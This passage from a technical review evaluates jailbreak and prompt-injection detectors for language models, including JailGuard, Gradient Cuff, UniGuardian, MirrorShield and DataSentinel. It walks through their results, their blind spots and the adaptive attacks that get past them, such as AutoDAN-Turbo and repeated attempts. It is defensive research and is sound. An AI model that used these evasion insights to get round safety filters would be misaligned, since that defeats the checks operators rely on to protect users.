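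JailGuard also works with models that take images. It has ten image mutators, including flips, crops and changes of colour. The default mix blurs the image with a probability of 0.45, rotates it with a probability of 0.34, and posterizes it (reduces the number of colours) with a probability of 0.21. The model's answers are still text, so JailGuard compares them in the same way, but with a slightly higher threshold of 0.025.

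### Results on 11,000 prompts

Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 text prompts and 1,000 prompts with images. The text set has 2,000 jailbreaks of seven types, 2,000 injections of five types and 6,000 harmless prompts. The image set has 400 attacks of three types and 600 harmless prompts. In 200 of the attack images, an algorithm changed the pixels slightly to push the model towards harmful answers. The other 200 contain written words that replace sensitive terms in a harmful request, half on a blank background and half in a generated picture.

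The protected models were GPT-3.5 for text and MiniGPT-4, an open model, for images. Every attack had already worked on the model it targeted. A text jailbreak counted as working only if the answer scored five out of five for harmfulness. Two of the researchers then checked the prompts and answers by hand, which took each of them about ten days.

JailGuard classified 86.14% of the text prompts and 82.90% of the image prompts correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 60% on either set. The best competing method on text, SmoothLLM with character swaps, scored 74.33%. It caught 45% of the attacks and flagged 6% of the harmless prompts. The best competing method on images scored 70.70%.

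The table shows how the choice of mutator affected the results on text. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the precision and detection rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Mutator | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation insertion | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| Random insertion | 70.2% | 11.3% |
| Targeted insertion | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| Synonyms | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| Translation | 83.4% | 20.7% |
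| Default mix of three | 86.1% | 13.8% |

Targeted insertion caught nine percentage points more attacks than random insertion, with almost the same number of false alarms. Synonyms and translation also caught many attacks, but they can slightly change the meaning of a harmless question, which then changes the model's answer. The default mix caught more attacks than any other mutator in the table and raised fewer false alarms than translation alone. On images, the default mix caught 88.25% of attacks and flagged 20.7% of harmless prompts.

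Different mutators work on different attacks. Translation caught 90% of attacks based on handwritten templates, probably because it rewrites the whole template. Punctuation insertion did worst on these long prompts. Synonym replacement caught 97% of attacks from TAP, a method in which a language model keeps refining a harmful request. It was also the best mutator on the plainest kind of injection, but it did worse than most on templates. The default mix caught over 70% of attacks in ten of the twelve text categories. One of the twelve contained only two prompts, so its result means little.

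### Why one odd answer is enough

Suppose each of eight copies has a 0.2 probability of breaking an attack, independently of the others. The probability that some copies break it but not all of them is

1 − 0.8⁸ − 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.83.

If a broken attack always produces a clearly different answer, JailGuard flags this attack 83% of the time, while the alterations would break it in a majority of the copies only 1% of the time. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, SmoothLLM got a single refusal from eight copies of a role-play jailbreak and let the prompt through, but JailGuard flagged it.

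More generally, if each copy breaks the attack with probability α, the probability of disagreement among N answers is 1 − (1 − α)^N − α^N. The last term is the case in which every copy breaks the attack. For a jailbreak, the all-refusals rule covers that case, so the term drops out. For an injection, it remains:

| α | Jailbreak flagged (N = 8) | Injection flagged (N = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 34% |
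| 0.2 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.95 | almost 100% | 34% |

A very fragile injection is therefore as hard for JailGuard to detect as a very sturdy one, even though the method relies on attacks being fragile. This means that stronger alterations don't always help.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much comparing the answers contributes. They kept JailGuard's altered copies but replaced the comparison with SmoothLLM's vote, which checks the answers for stock refusal phrases. The detection rate fell from 86.10% to 41.80%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 13.8% to 4.8%. Checking one randomly chosen answer for a refusal caught 40.45% of the attacks, so the vote caught barely more than checking a single answer.

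JailGuard can react to a minority of the answers, and it can detect a changed answer that isn't a refusal. This experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages over a vote. Half of the attacks were injections, which a search for refusals mostly misses. If the vote caught no injections, it would have had to catch about 84% of the jailbreaks to reach its 41.80%. Most of JailGuard's gain would then come from detecting injections, and the 83% in the example would be weak evidence about the improvement on jailbreaks.

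Another experiment shows that the comparison of answers needs gentle alterations. When Zhang and colleagues combined the comparison with SmoothLLM's character swaps, it still caught 84.48% of attacks, but it also flagged about 36% of harmless prompts. Its accuracy was 72.32%, slightly below that of SmoothLLM's own vote with the same kind of swaps. The comparison did better than the vote with SmoothLLM's other two kinds of change, insertions and patches.

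### The price of reacting to one answer

The same arithmetic applies to harmless prompts. If each copy has a 2% chance of getting an answer that differs enough to trigger the flag, JailGuard flags

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%

of harmless prompts. The measured rate of 13.8% corresponds to a chance of about 1.8% per copy, if the copies are independent and all harmless prompts are equally stable. A model can therefore answer consistently more than 98% of the time and still cause a false alarm on about one harmless prompt in seven.

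Making more copies raises both rates:

| Copies | Jailbreak flagged (α = 0.2) | Harmless prompt flagged (2% per copy) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 48% |

Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the number of copies, N, on 1,000 text prompts and 200 image prompts. As N rose from 2 to 32, JailGuard's detection rate with the default mix rose from 66.25% to 100% on text and from 60% to 100% on images. But for most mutators, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies, then fell as false alarms increased. With synonyms or translation, accuracy sometimes fell below SmoothLLM's best result.

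As copies are added, the measured detection rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts for a single value of α. Catching 66.25% of jailbreaks with two copies would require an α of about 0.42, and eight copies would then catch almost 99%. With eight copies, JailGuard caught 86.10% on the full set. Some attacks probably break in nearly every copy while others rarely break, and an average hides the attacks that rarely break, as it did in the relaxed guarantee for SmoothLLM. The loss of very fragile injections may also contribute.

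The number of copies also affects whether a single odd answer triggers the flag. If one answer has a similarity of 0.60 to all the others, which are identical, the largest divergence is about 0.065 with eight answers, enough to trigger the flag, but only 0.019 with 32, just short of the threshold. An operator who changes N should therefore choose a new threshold.

Some harmless prompts produce different answers even when they aren't altered. For example, the model may offer new names each time it receives the prompt "Suggest some names for a friendly group in telegram". Such open-ended requests are JailGuard's main source of false alarms, but a factual question can also cause one if the model words its answer differently. When asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, GPT-3.5 gave the same basic answer to most copies, but a few answers were worded so differently that the divergence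 reached 0.11. JailGuard measures differences in vocabulary, so it can't distinguish those caused by a failed attack from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

JailGuard also misses attacks with mildly harmful content that the model treats as an ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for a story about smuggling. The model answers such a request almost regardless of wording, so altering the prompt doesn't produce a refusal.

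Zhang and colleagues found that most of the errors came from the random choice of mutators, because at least one mutator in the default mix would have classified the prompt correctly if JailGuard had used it for all the copies. They estimate that correcting all these errors would raise accuracy to 95.89% on text and 98.20% on images. No operator can expect to reach this upper limit, since choosing the right mutator for each prompt would require knowing in advance whether it is an attack.

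### Tuning and testing on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues used 70% of their dataset to choose the three mutators in the mix, their probabilities and the thresholds. They then reported results on the whole dataset, so they measured the 86.14% mostly on prompts they had already used to set up the detector.

Reusing the same prompts probably has a modest effect, because the tuning involved only a few choices and thousands of prompts. Accuracy isn't very sensitive to the threshold either, as most mutators were around 80% accurate on the tuning data for any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1. The probabilities matter somewhat more. With the same three mutators but random probabilities, accuracy on text was 82.97%, about three percentage points lower than with the tuned probabilities. Some of that difference may reflect a good fit to these particular prompts.

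A larger problem is that the other 30% contains the same types of attack. Testing only on those prompts would have removed the overlap, but it wouldn't have shown how JailGuard handles a new type. To test that, the researchers would have had to leave some types of attack out of tuning entirely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that JailGuard may perform worse on unseen attacks and that its settings are specific to each model. They recommend tuning it again for each system it protects.

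### Newer models

The main experiments used old models, MiniGPT-4 from 2023 and a version of GPT-3.5 from November of that year. When Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a sample of 100 attacks, each mutator's detection rate rose by 2% to 13%.

This is weak evidence that JailGuard would protect GPT-4o. The attacks came from the collection that had worked on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o may have refused many of them. If it refused every copy, the all-refusals rule would flag the prompt, even though the attack posed no threat to GPT-4o. The sample also contained no harmless prompts, so it can't show how often JailGuard raises false alarms.

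Other researchers have tested JailGuard on more recent models that take both text and images, with mostly poor but widely varying results. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) used equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, some with images and some without. On LLaVA-1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters, JailGuard caught 86.0% of attacks, about the same share as in the original tests, but flagged 35.3% of harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-VL, another open model of about the same size, it caught 64.1% of attacks and flagged 51.9% of harmless prompts, for an accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

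The researchers used the original thresholds, and new ones might have reduced the false alarms. But no threshold could have separated the two groups well on Qwen2.5-VL, because the scores put them in the wrong order slightly more often than not. The auROC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* gives several reasons for the failures. Some attacks worked on every copy. In others, the model gave a long refusal before the harmful answer, so the average vector looked much like that of a plain refusal. Rotating a photograph could also change the model's answer to a harmless question about it. In one example, the model read blurred letters differently each time.

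Some of JailGuard's misses were also harmless, because Qwen2.5-VL consistently refused the attacks. Its answers therefore diverged little, and the test counted a miss even though the model was safe. The original tests excluded attacks that didn't work on the protected model. JailGuard's all-refusals rule should also have caught any prompt that the model refused in every copy, but the paper's description of its implementation doesn't mention that rule. The researchers warn that their configuration might be suboptimal and might underestimate the method. The detection rates are therefore less reliable than the false-alarm rates, which the refused attacks don't affect.

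A different group tested JailGuard on three collections of image attacks in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its average auROC was 0.547 on LLaVA-1.6, barely better than guessing, but 0.809 on Qwen-VL-Chat, a predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL. The earlier replication, which used different prompts, found 0.778 on LLaVA-1.6, so JailGuard's results seem to depend on the prompts at least as much as on the age of the model.

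Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that look harmful, such as innocent questions that mention crime or weapons. JailGuard flagged up to 44.5% of them. A model may refuse some altered copies of such a prompt and answer others, and JailGuard flags this inconsistency just as it flags a jailbreak that fails in some copies.

Both groups were presenting their own detectors, which use the protected model's hidden states and did much better in their tests. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also introduces a new detector. In its tests on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM, existing detectors with access to the model's internals generally had a higher average auROC than JailGuard and two other methods without that access, but they didn't always do better on the attack each handled worst.

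All three comparisons used models that take images, and a failure caused by rotating a photograph has no direct equivalent in text, so the results don't refute the 86.14% figure for text. They do show that JailGuard's default settings can't be relied on for a new model. An operator would need to measure both detection and false alarms on their own system before using it.

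## Other tests of how a prompt behaves when disturbed

JailGuard reacts to any disagreement between answers, so it raises false alarms on harmless prompts whose answers would have varied anyway. Other detectors also disturb the prompt, or replace it, but each look for a more specific signal: a refusal, a shift in values inside the protected model, an answer that doesn't resemble a refusal, or a planted instruction that a model fails to carry out.

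### Searching for noise that brings back a refusal

Lin, Niu and colleagues presented a detector in 2026 that, like SmoothLLM, relies on jailbreaks being fragile. It tries many changes to the prompt one after another and flags the prompt if any change produces a refusal, whereas SmoothLLM takes a vote over a few random changes.

One test changes a prompt's embeddings instead of its characters. An embedding is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that a model converts a token into before processing it. The size of a change is easy to control with embeddings but not with words, because deleting "not" changes a sentence's meaning far more than deleting "a".

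To find out which changes restore refusals, Lin, Niu and colleagues added noise to successful jailbreaks at strengths from −30 to +30, in steps of 0.05. Noise in the last token restored refusals most often, while noise in the model's deeper layers rarely did. Changing one number in an embedding worked as well as changing 20. Above a strength of about 20, the model tended to produce gibberish. Below that there was no simple pattern, and a strength that produced a refusal could be right next to one that had no effect. The detector therefore has to search for a strength that works instead of using a fixed one.

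A shortcut makes the search faster. Lin, Niu and colleagues collected about 1,000 disturbances that had produced refusals and looked up the token closest to each altered embedding. Three tokens accounted for 90% of the results on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and "aquarium" alone accounted for 59% on Qwen2.5, although they had expected the results to be scattered over the vocabulary. These anchor tokens have no obvious connection with refusing.

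The search first moves a token's embedding towards each anchor in four steps and checks the model's answer at every step. If the model never refuses, the search tries random strengths and narrows the range whenever the answer turns into gibberish. It stops at the first refusal or after a fixed number of tries. With 50 tries, the detection rate reached about 90%.

The table shows the detection rates for five attacks on three open models. I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated method that draws on several jailbreak strategies. The false-alarm rates come from AlpacaEval and IFEval, two collections of ordinary instructions.

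| Protected model | GCG | PAIR | Random search | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13B) | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 65% | 0–1% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 1–2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 100% | 87% | 98% | 99% | 52% | 0% |

The perfect score for PAIR on Llama 2 is puzzling, because the test set was supposed to contain only jailbreaks that had worked, and PAIR never succeeded against that model in the paper's comparison of defences. The weak results on AutoDAN-Turbo are more informative. On Qwen2.5, the detector reduced that attack's success rate only from 60% to 29%. Prompts from all five attacks were also used to find the anchor tokens, so the table doesn't show how well the detector would work on a new type of attack.

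### Do harmless prompts ever produce a refusal?

Lin, Niu and colleagues write that even an exhaustive search found no noise that made a model refuse a harmless prompt. Their own false alarms contradict this as a general claim. On Llama 2, the detector flagged 2% of IFEval, or about 11 of its 541 instructions. Unless the model refused those instructions without any noise, the detector's search must have found noise that made it refuse, and an exhaustive search would have found some too. They probably tried the exhaustive search on only a few harmless prompts, since it takes about an hour of processor time per prompt. Elsewhere they say only that such noise is "less likely" to turn up, which their results support.

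The false-alarm rates are still low for a detector that reacts to one refusal among many tries. If the tries are independent, a rate of 2% over 50 tries means that each try has only a 0.04% chance of making the model refuse a harmless prompt. Noise often changes the wording of an answer, which is enough to set off JailGuard, but it almost never turns an answer to an ordinary instruction into a refusal.

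That may not hold for harmless questions about crime or weapons. If a model is already close to refusing such a question, a little noise may be enough to make it refuse. AlpacaEval and IFEval aren't designed to test this.

### Transfer to models behind an interface

The search needs access to the protected model's embeddings. When a closed model doesn't provide that access, Lin, Niu and colleagues run the search on an open model, replace the altered embeddings with the nearest words and send the reworded prompt to the closed model. If that model refuses, the detector flags the original prompt.

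With one rewording per prompt, this caught 33% of PAIR attacks on GPT-4.1 and 27% on Gemini-2.5. Trying many rewordings raised the rates to 71% and 83%. For AutoDAN-Turbo, they rose from 18% to 56% on GPT-4.1 and from 22% to 76% on Gemini-2.5. The tables for this version give only detection rates, although each extra rewording gives the closed model another chance to refuse a harmless prompt.

The detection rates may also be too high. When Lin, Niu and colleagues tested the rewordings on Qwen2.5 itself, they caught 71% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks, compared with 52% for the original search. The rewordings should catch fewer attacks than the search, because each rewording starts from a disturbance that the search has found. Either the search ran for longer in this test, or the 71% covers only attacks for which the search had already succeeded. If it covers only those attacks, the figures for GPT-4.1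 and Gemini-2.5 would also leave out the attacks for which the search failed.

### Comparison with earlier defences

Lin, Niu and colleagues also measured how well models followed instructions with each defence in place. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5, with averages calculated from the individual attacks. RESTA is a variant of SmoothLLM that adds random noise to embeddings.

| Defence | Attack success, average of five | Attack success, AutoDAN-Turbo | IFEval accuracy |
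|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 44% | 53% | 31.3% |
| RESTA | 33% | 49% | 57.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 21% | 34% | 34.4% |
| Noise search | 7% | 29% | 61.6% |

RESTA and the noise search both disturb embeddings, so the large difference between them probably comes from the noise search looking for a refusal instead of voting over random noise as RESTA does.

Erase-and-check stopped many attacks but nearly halved the model's accuracy on ordinary instructions, presumably because it blocked many of them. SmoothLLM reduced accuracy even more, because it answers an altered copy of the instruction. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) reports similar problems. In its tests, erase-and-check rejected almost every harmless prompt when the protected model served as its own filter. Llama 2 scored 27.1% on MMLU with SmoothLLM and 41.1% with a perplexity filter. MMLU is a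 multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

On attacks against Qwen2.5, GuardReasoner, a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, caught 97% of PAIR prompts and 65% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, more than the noise search did. Llama Guard 3 caught 61% and 18%. But GuardReasoner also flagged 38% of the harmless prompts in AlpacaEval and 24% of those in IFEval, while Llama Guard 3 flagged none in AlpacaEval and 4% in IFEval. Because the detectors had different false-alarm rates, the comparison doesn't show which one best separates attacks from harmless prompts. Both classifiers have a practical advantage over the noise search because they need only the text of the prompt.

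### Gradient Cuff and the slope of the refusal loss

Gradient Cuff, the detector that Hu and colleagues built, makes use of the randomness in a model's answers. A model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss as the probability that the model doesn't refuse, and estimate it from N answers:

f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N.

If f(x) is below 0.5, the model refuses more often than not, and Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt immediately. Otherwise it measures how steeply the loss changes when the prompt changes slightly. It adds the same small random vector, μ·u, to the embedding of every token, samples another N answers, and repeats this with P different vectors. The estimated slope is the length of

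g(x) = Σ_{i=1}^{P} [ (f(x + μ·u_i) − f(x)) / μ ] · u_i.

Hu and colleagues found that jailbreaks typically have a steep slope, meaning that small changes strongly affect whether the model refuses. They set the threshold using harmless prompts, so that the detector rejects at most a chosen share of them, such as 5%. With N and P both set to 10, checking a prompt can require 110 answers.

With so few answers, the estimated slope may partly reflect random variation in how often the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, whatever noise is added. Two batches of ten answers will contain different numbers of refusals about 81% of the time. One extra refusal changes f by 0.1, which becomes 5 when divided by Hu and colleagues' μ of 0.02. The estimated slope would then be nonzero even though the true slope is zero. For a harmless prompt that the model never refuses, every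 difference is zero. Gradient Cuff may therefore work largely by detecting prompts that the model refuses only some of the time. That could still be a useful signal, but a company could measure it without access to the embeddings.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, with six kinds of attack based on 100 harmful requests:

| Protected model | Detection, first step only | Detection, both steps | False alarms, both steps |
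|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 69.8% | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna | 29.6% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

Gradient Cuff's first step catches only prompts that the model would usually have refused, so the detection rates overstate how much protection the detector adds. Of the attacks that got past the first step, the slope test caught 61% on Llama 2 and 63% on Vicuna. Llama Guard 2, which doesn't need access to the protected model, caught 76.0% of all attacks on Llama 2 and 77.3% on Vicuna, with a false alarm rate of 4.0%. On Vicuna, it was about as good as Gradient Cuff.

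### Masking words and watching the answer's probability

UniGuardian, the detector by Lin, Lao and colleagues, looks for a few words that control the model's answer. If a hidden instruction in a CV makes the model write "approve", masking a key word in that instruction should make "approve" much less likely, while masking a word in the candidate's address should make little difference.

The model first answers the original prompt. UniGuardian then makes twice as many masked copies as the prompt has words, and masks only a few words in each, about four for a 100-word prompt. It doesn't let the model write new answers to these copies. It attaches the original answer to each copy and reads the model's logits for the possible tokens at every position. For copy i and an answer of k tokens, the shift is

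S_i = (1/k) · Σ_{j=1}^{k} (σ(L_ij) − σ(L_bj))²,

where L_ij contains the logits for the masked copy, L_bj those for the original prompt, and σ again converts logits into numbers between 0 and 1. The prompt's suspicion score is the largest shift, measured in standard deviations above the average shift.

Because the score is relative, it is high only if a small share of the copies stand out. Suppose masking either breaks an attack completely or has no effect. The copies that break it lie 4.9 standard deviations above the average if they make up 4% of the total, but only one standard deviation above it if they make up half. An attack that depends on many words can therefore look less suspicious than one that depends on a single word. Lin, Lao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting an entire prompt weakens the signal. Harmless prompts can also score high, since masking "France" in a question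 about the capital of France also changes the answer.

The UniGuardian paper tested its method on four models with about 3 to 70 billion parameters and counted only attacks that had worked. On the five prompt sets that contained injections or jailbreaks, UniGuardian's auROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.90. The paper describes UniGuardian as consistently the best detector, but another method had a higher auROC in three of the 20 comparisons. SmoothLLM did better in two of these, and a general-purpose language model in the third.

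UniGuardian did better on backdoors, with values of 0.94 or more. In a backdoor attack, someone has trained the model to misbehave when a certain word or phrase appears. The method suits these attacks well because they depend on just a few words.

An auROC doesn't tell an operator how many attacks a detector will catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) warns against judging detectors by auROC alone. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an auROC of 0.8 would catch only about 13% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, or 32% at 5%. UniGuardian's rates could be better or worse, depending on how its scores are distributed. UniGuardian also needs the model's logits, so it is mainly an option for companies that run their own models.

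### Comparing a prompt with a harmless mirror

*MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole prompt instead of altering parts of it. A specially trained language model writes "mirrors", which are harmless texts with about the same length and grammar as the prompt. For "He makes a cake", a mirror might be "She reads a book". Another language model checks the mirrors, and the detector compares how the protected model processes the prompt and the mirrors.

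The comparison uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token when it builds its representation of another. For token i, the weights a_ij add up to 1, and their entropy is

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij · ln a_ij.

The entropy is 0 if all the weight falls on one token and highest if it is spread evenly. MirrorShield calculates the average difference in entropy between two mirrors and divides it by the average difference between the prompt and the first mirror:

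ratio = |H(mirror 1) − H(mirror 2)| / |H(prompt) − H(mirror 1)|.

A harmless prompt should differ from a mirror about as much as two mirrors differ from each other, so the ratio should be close to 1. If the mirrors differ by 0.2 and the prompt differs from the first mirror by 0.5, the ratio is 0.4 and the detector flags the prompt. The texts must have the same number of tokens for the comparison to work. When Pu and colleagues stopped controlling the length of the mirrors, attacks succeeded as often as without any defence.

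MirrorShield has the protected model simplify a flagged prompt or consider whether it involves sensitive topics, and repeats this until the ratio rises above the threshold, rather than refusing the prompt immediately. Pu and colleagues tested the whole system against ten attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. The average attack success rate fell from 32–73% to 0.6–3.6%.

Those figures combine detection with the follow-up questions. The only direct test of detection used 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts on Llama 2. Accuracy was 97% with a threshold of 0.80 but only 75% with a threshold of 0.90, and Pu and colleagues chose the 0.80 threshold using the same 200 prompts. One text generator produced all the mirrors, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble human writing. Testing on a larger and more varied set of harmless prompts would show whether MirrorShield flags unusual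 but harmless writing as an attack. Like UniGuardian, MirrorShield needs access to the model's internals.

### Comparing the answer with typical refusals

A detector with access only to the model's answer can check whether that answer looks like a refusal. SmoothLLM does this with a list of stock phrases, which fails when a refusal uses other wording. Measures of general similarity, such as the one in JailGuard, can rate opposite answers as similar because "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" use nearly the same words.

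*NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) uses NegBLEURT, a similarity score that is sensitive to negation. In tests with altered prompts, this score separated successful from failed attacks better than ordinary similarity did, although the two groups still overlapped. The detector picks the sentence of an answer that most resembles a refusal or an apology, or the first sentence if there is none, and compares it with about 50 typical refusals.

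The detector uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly divides a set of items by random cuts. An unusual item tends to be separated from the rest in fewer cuts than items that resemble each other. Sleem and colleagues set the algorithm to identify a single outlier. If that outlier is the answer rather than one of the refusals, the detector reports a successful jailbreak. An operator doesn't have to choose a similarity threshold.

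Sleem and colleagues tested their detector on 161 harmful prompts, only some of which had jailbroken the model. On Llama 2, it caught every successful jailbreak. Judging from the reported percentages, there were 74 of these, and the detector also flagged 17 of the 87 failed attempts. On the same prompts, JailGuard caught only 8% of successful attacks and SmoothLLM 9.5%. On Google's Gemma 2, SmoothLLM caught 98.5% and was more accurate than the new detector. Sleem and colleagues say that JailGuard's results are hard to reproduce because its implementation details and thresholds are unclear, so its low score may partly reflect their version of it.

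All 161 prompts were harmful, and the detector would probably flag harmless ones too, because the answer to a request for a pancake recipe, for example, looks nothing like a refusal. The method can show whether a model refused a request already known to be harmful, but to find attacks in ordinary traffic it needs another detector to pick out the harmful requests first. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) uses a simplified version that checks several answers for inconsistencies, which makes it more like JailGuard.

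### Planting an instruction with a known answer

Looking for refusals doesn't help with most injections. Known-answer detection instead checks whether a language model still follows a planted instruction when given the suspect text. The service generates a random secret key and tells the model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. It then adds the outside document, such as a CV. The document passes if the model repeats the key. Otherwise, the model has probably followed an instruction in the document.

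The method needs no access to the protected model, because a separate detection model can run the test. An attacker can't simply include the right answer in the document, because the key is random.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) compared five detectors and found known-answer detection the most effective, but none sufficient. With GPT-4 as the detection model, some injections went undetected because GPT-4 ignored the injected text and still followed the planted instruction. A model that resists injections well is therefore a poor choice for this test.

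*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reverses this by training the detection model to be easier to hijack. Training alternates between two stages. In one, an algorithm adjusts injected text so that it misleads the protected model while the detection model still repeats the key. In the other, the detection model learns to stop repeating the key when given such text, but to keep repeating it when given a clean document. Training requires access to the models' internals, but the finished detector needs only the document.

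Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel with seven ordinary tasks, nine injected tasks, nine existing attacks and six language models. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of attacks of any type and raised almost no false alarms. Standard known-answer detection missed up to 21% of algorithmically optimised attacks and flagged up to 10% of clean documents for some tasks. Documents full of legitimate instructions could still cause false alarms.

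DataSentinel is less effective when the injected task is the same as the assigned one. For example, an attacker may be able to get a message past a spam filter without a new instruction, just by adding text that makes the message look legitimate. The filter then does its assigned job but gets the wrong answer. Because the message contains no instruction for the detection model to follow, that model repeats the key.

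The test can also flag injections that would have failed. *BASIS* (2026) points out that most injection detectors, including known-answer detection, don't estimate whether the protected model would follow the injected instruction. DataSentinel's detection model is deliberately easier to mislead than an ordinary model, so it may block documents that the protected model would have handled correctly. JailGuard and UniGuardian avoid this problem by testing the protected model itself.

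## How detectors are tested against attackers who adapt

Most published detection rates come from static tests, which use a fixed set of prompts. A real attacker whose prompt is blocked can try another. Adaptive tests are meant to account for this, but their results depend on how hard the tester tries to break the detector, and the tester is often the person who built it.

### What an adaptive test has to specify

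A success rate against an adaptive attacker means little without a description of the attacker, starting with what they know. Someone who has a copy of the detector can search for a way past it on their own computer, without sending suspicious prompts to the service. Anyone can do this with open classifiers such as Llama Guard. Kumar and colleagues had this kind of access when they used GCG to attack their own DistilBERT filter, and every harmful prompt got through.

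If a service only answers or refuses, an attacker learns very little from each attempt. If it also returns the detector's numerical score, the attacker can tell whether a failed attempt came close, which makes the search for a successful attack much faster.

The number of attempts can matter more than the detection rate. Suppose a detector stops 99% of attempts, and each new attempt has the same independent 1% chance of success. The probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in n attempts is

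1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 500. Real attempts aren't independent, and a service may ban the account long before the 500th. But a test that allows one attempt per prompt can't show what happens when someone keeps trying.

The test should report the attack success rate, since a prompt that evades the detector but no longer jailbreaks the model is useless to the attacker. An adaptive attacker can return to the original prompt whenever a change makes it worse, so adaptive attacks should succeed at least as often as the static attacks they start from, apart from random variation. If they succeed less often, the test used a poor attack, and the low rate isn't evidence of a good detector.

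A comparison between detectors also needs equal false-alarm rates, measured on the same harmless prompts, because lowering the threshold makes almost any detector harder to beat.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences it tested, so a good result against weak attacks is little evidence that a defence will withstand stronger ones.

### An attack on one of JailGuard's rules

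Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard against an attacker who knows how its targeted mutators choose the sentences they alter most heavily. They took 200 attack prompts from their collection and adapted them to mislead this choice. As controls, they also ran two mutators that alter characters at random and therefore don't choose sentences at all. The table gives the share of attacks that JailGuard detected with each mutator:

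| Mutator | Original prompts | Adapted prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90.0% | 84.0% | −6.0 |
| Targeted insertion | 84.0% | 82.5% | −1.5 |
| Random replacement | 82.0% | 80.0% | −2.0 |
| Random insertion | 80.0% | 78.5% | −1.5 |

Targeted replacement missed 12 more of the 200 prompts after the adaptation. Random replacement missed four more, although it has no selection rule to attack. The changed text or chance may have caused those four misses, and the same cause probably affected targeted replacement too. Subtracting four from 12 leaves eight misses, or about four percentage points, to attribute to the attack on the selection rule. The same subtraction for the insertion mutators leaves no misses to attribute to it.

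Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that misleading JailGuard's selection rule helps an attacker little, because the targeted mutators also make random changes elsewhere in the prompt. This is narrower than their conclusion that JailGuard can withstand adaptive attacks. The selection rule is an optional refinement. JailGuard reaches its verdict by comparing the model's answers, and the researchers did not try to defeat that comparison in their test.

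The attacker in this test was also weak because Zhang and colleagues adapted each prompt by a fixed recipe, without using the detector's verdict to improve it. They didn't test the default mix of mutators, which they recommend, and they give no false-alarm rate for this experiment.

The test results don't show how many adapted prompts still worked on GPT-3.5. Because of JailGuard's all-refusals rule, some of the successful detections may have been prompts that had stopped working.

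### Automated attacks on a defended model

Lin, Niu and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom by running two automated attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, against models that already had a defence in place. The attacks could react to the defence while they searched for a prompt. The table shows AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate in percent, with the static test result before each arrow and the adaptive test result after it.

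| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 31 | 60 |
| Noise search | 26 → 33 | 10 → 17 | 29 → 30 |
| Erase-and-check | 37 → 50 | 14 → 23 | 34 → 41 |
| RESTA | 44 → 48 | 20 → 25 | 49 → 46 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 → 52 | 24 → 28 | 53 → 49 |

Attacks had the lowest success rate against the noise search, Lin, Niu and colleagues' own detector, on every model in both tests. The detector also held up well against PAIR, whose success rate rose from 0% to 2% on Vicuna and stayed at 0% on Llama 2 and 4% on Qwen2.5. But AutoDAN-Turbo remained a serious threat. After adapting, it succeeded 44% as often on Vicuna as it did with no defence, 55% as often on Llama 2 and 50% as often on Qwen2.5.

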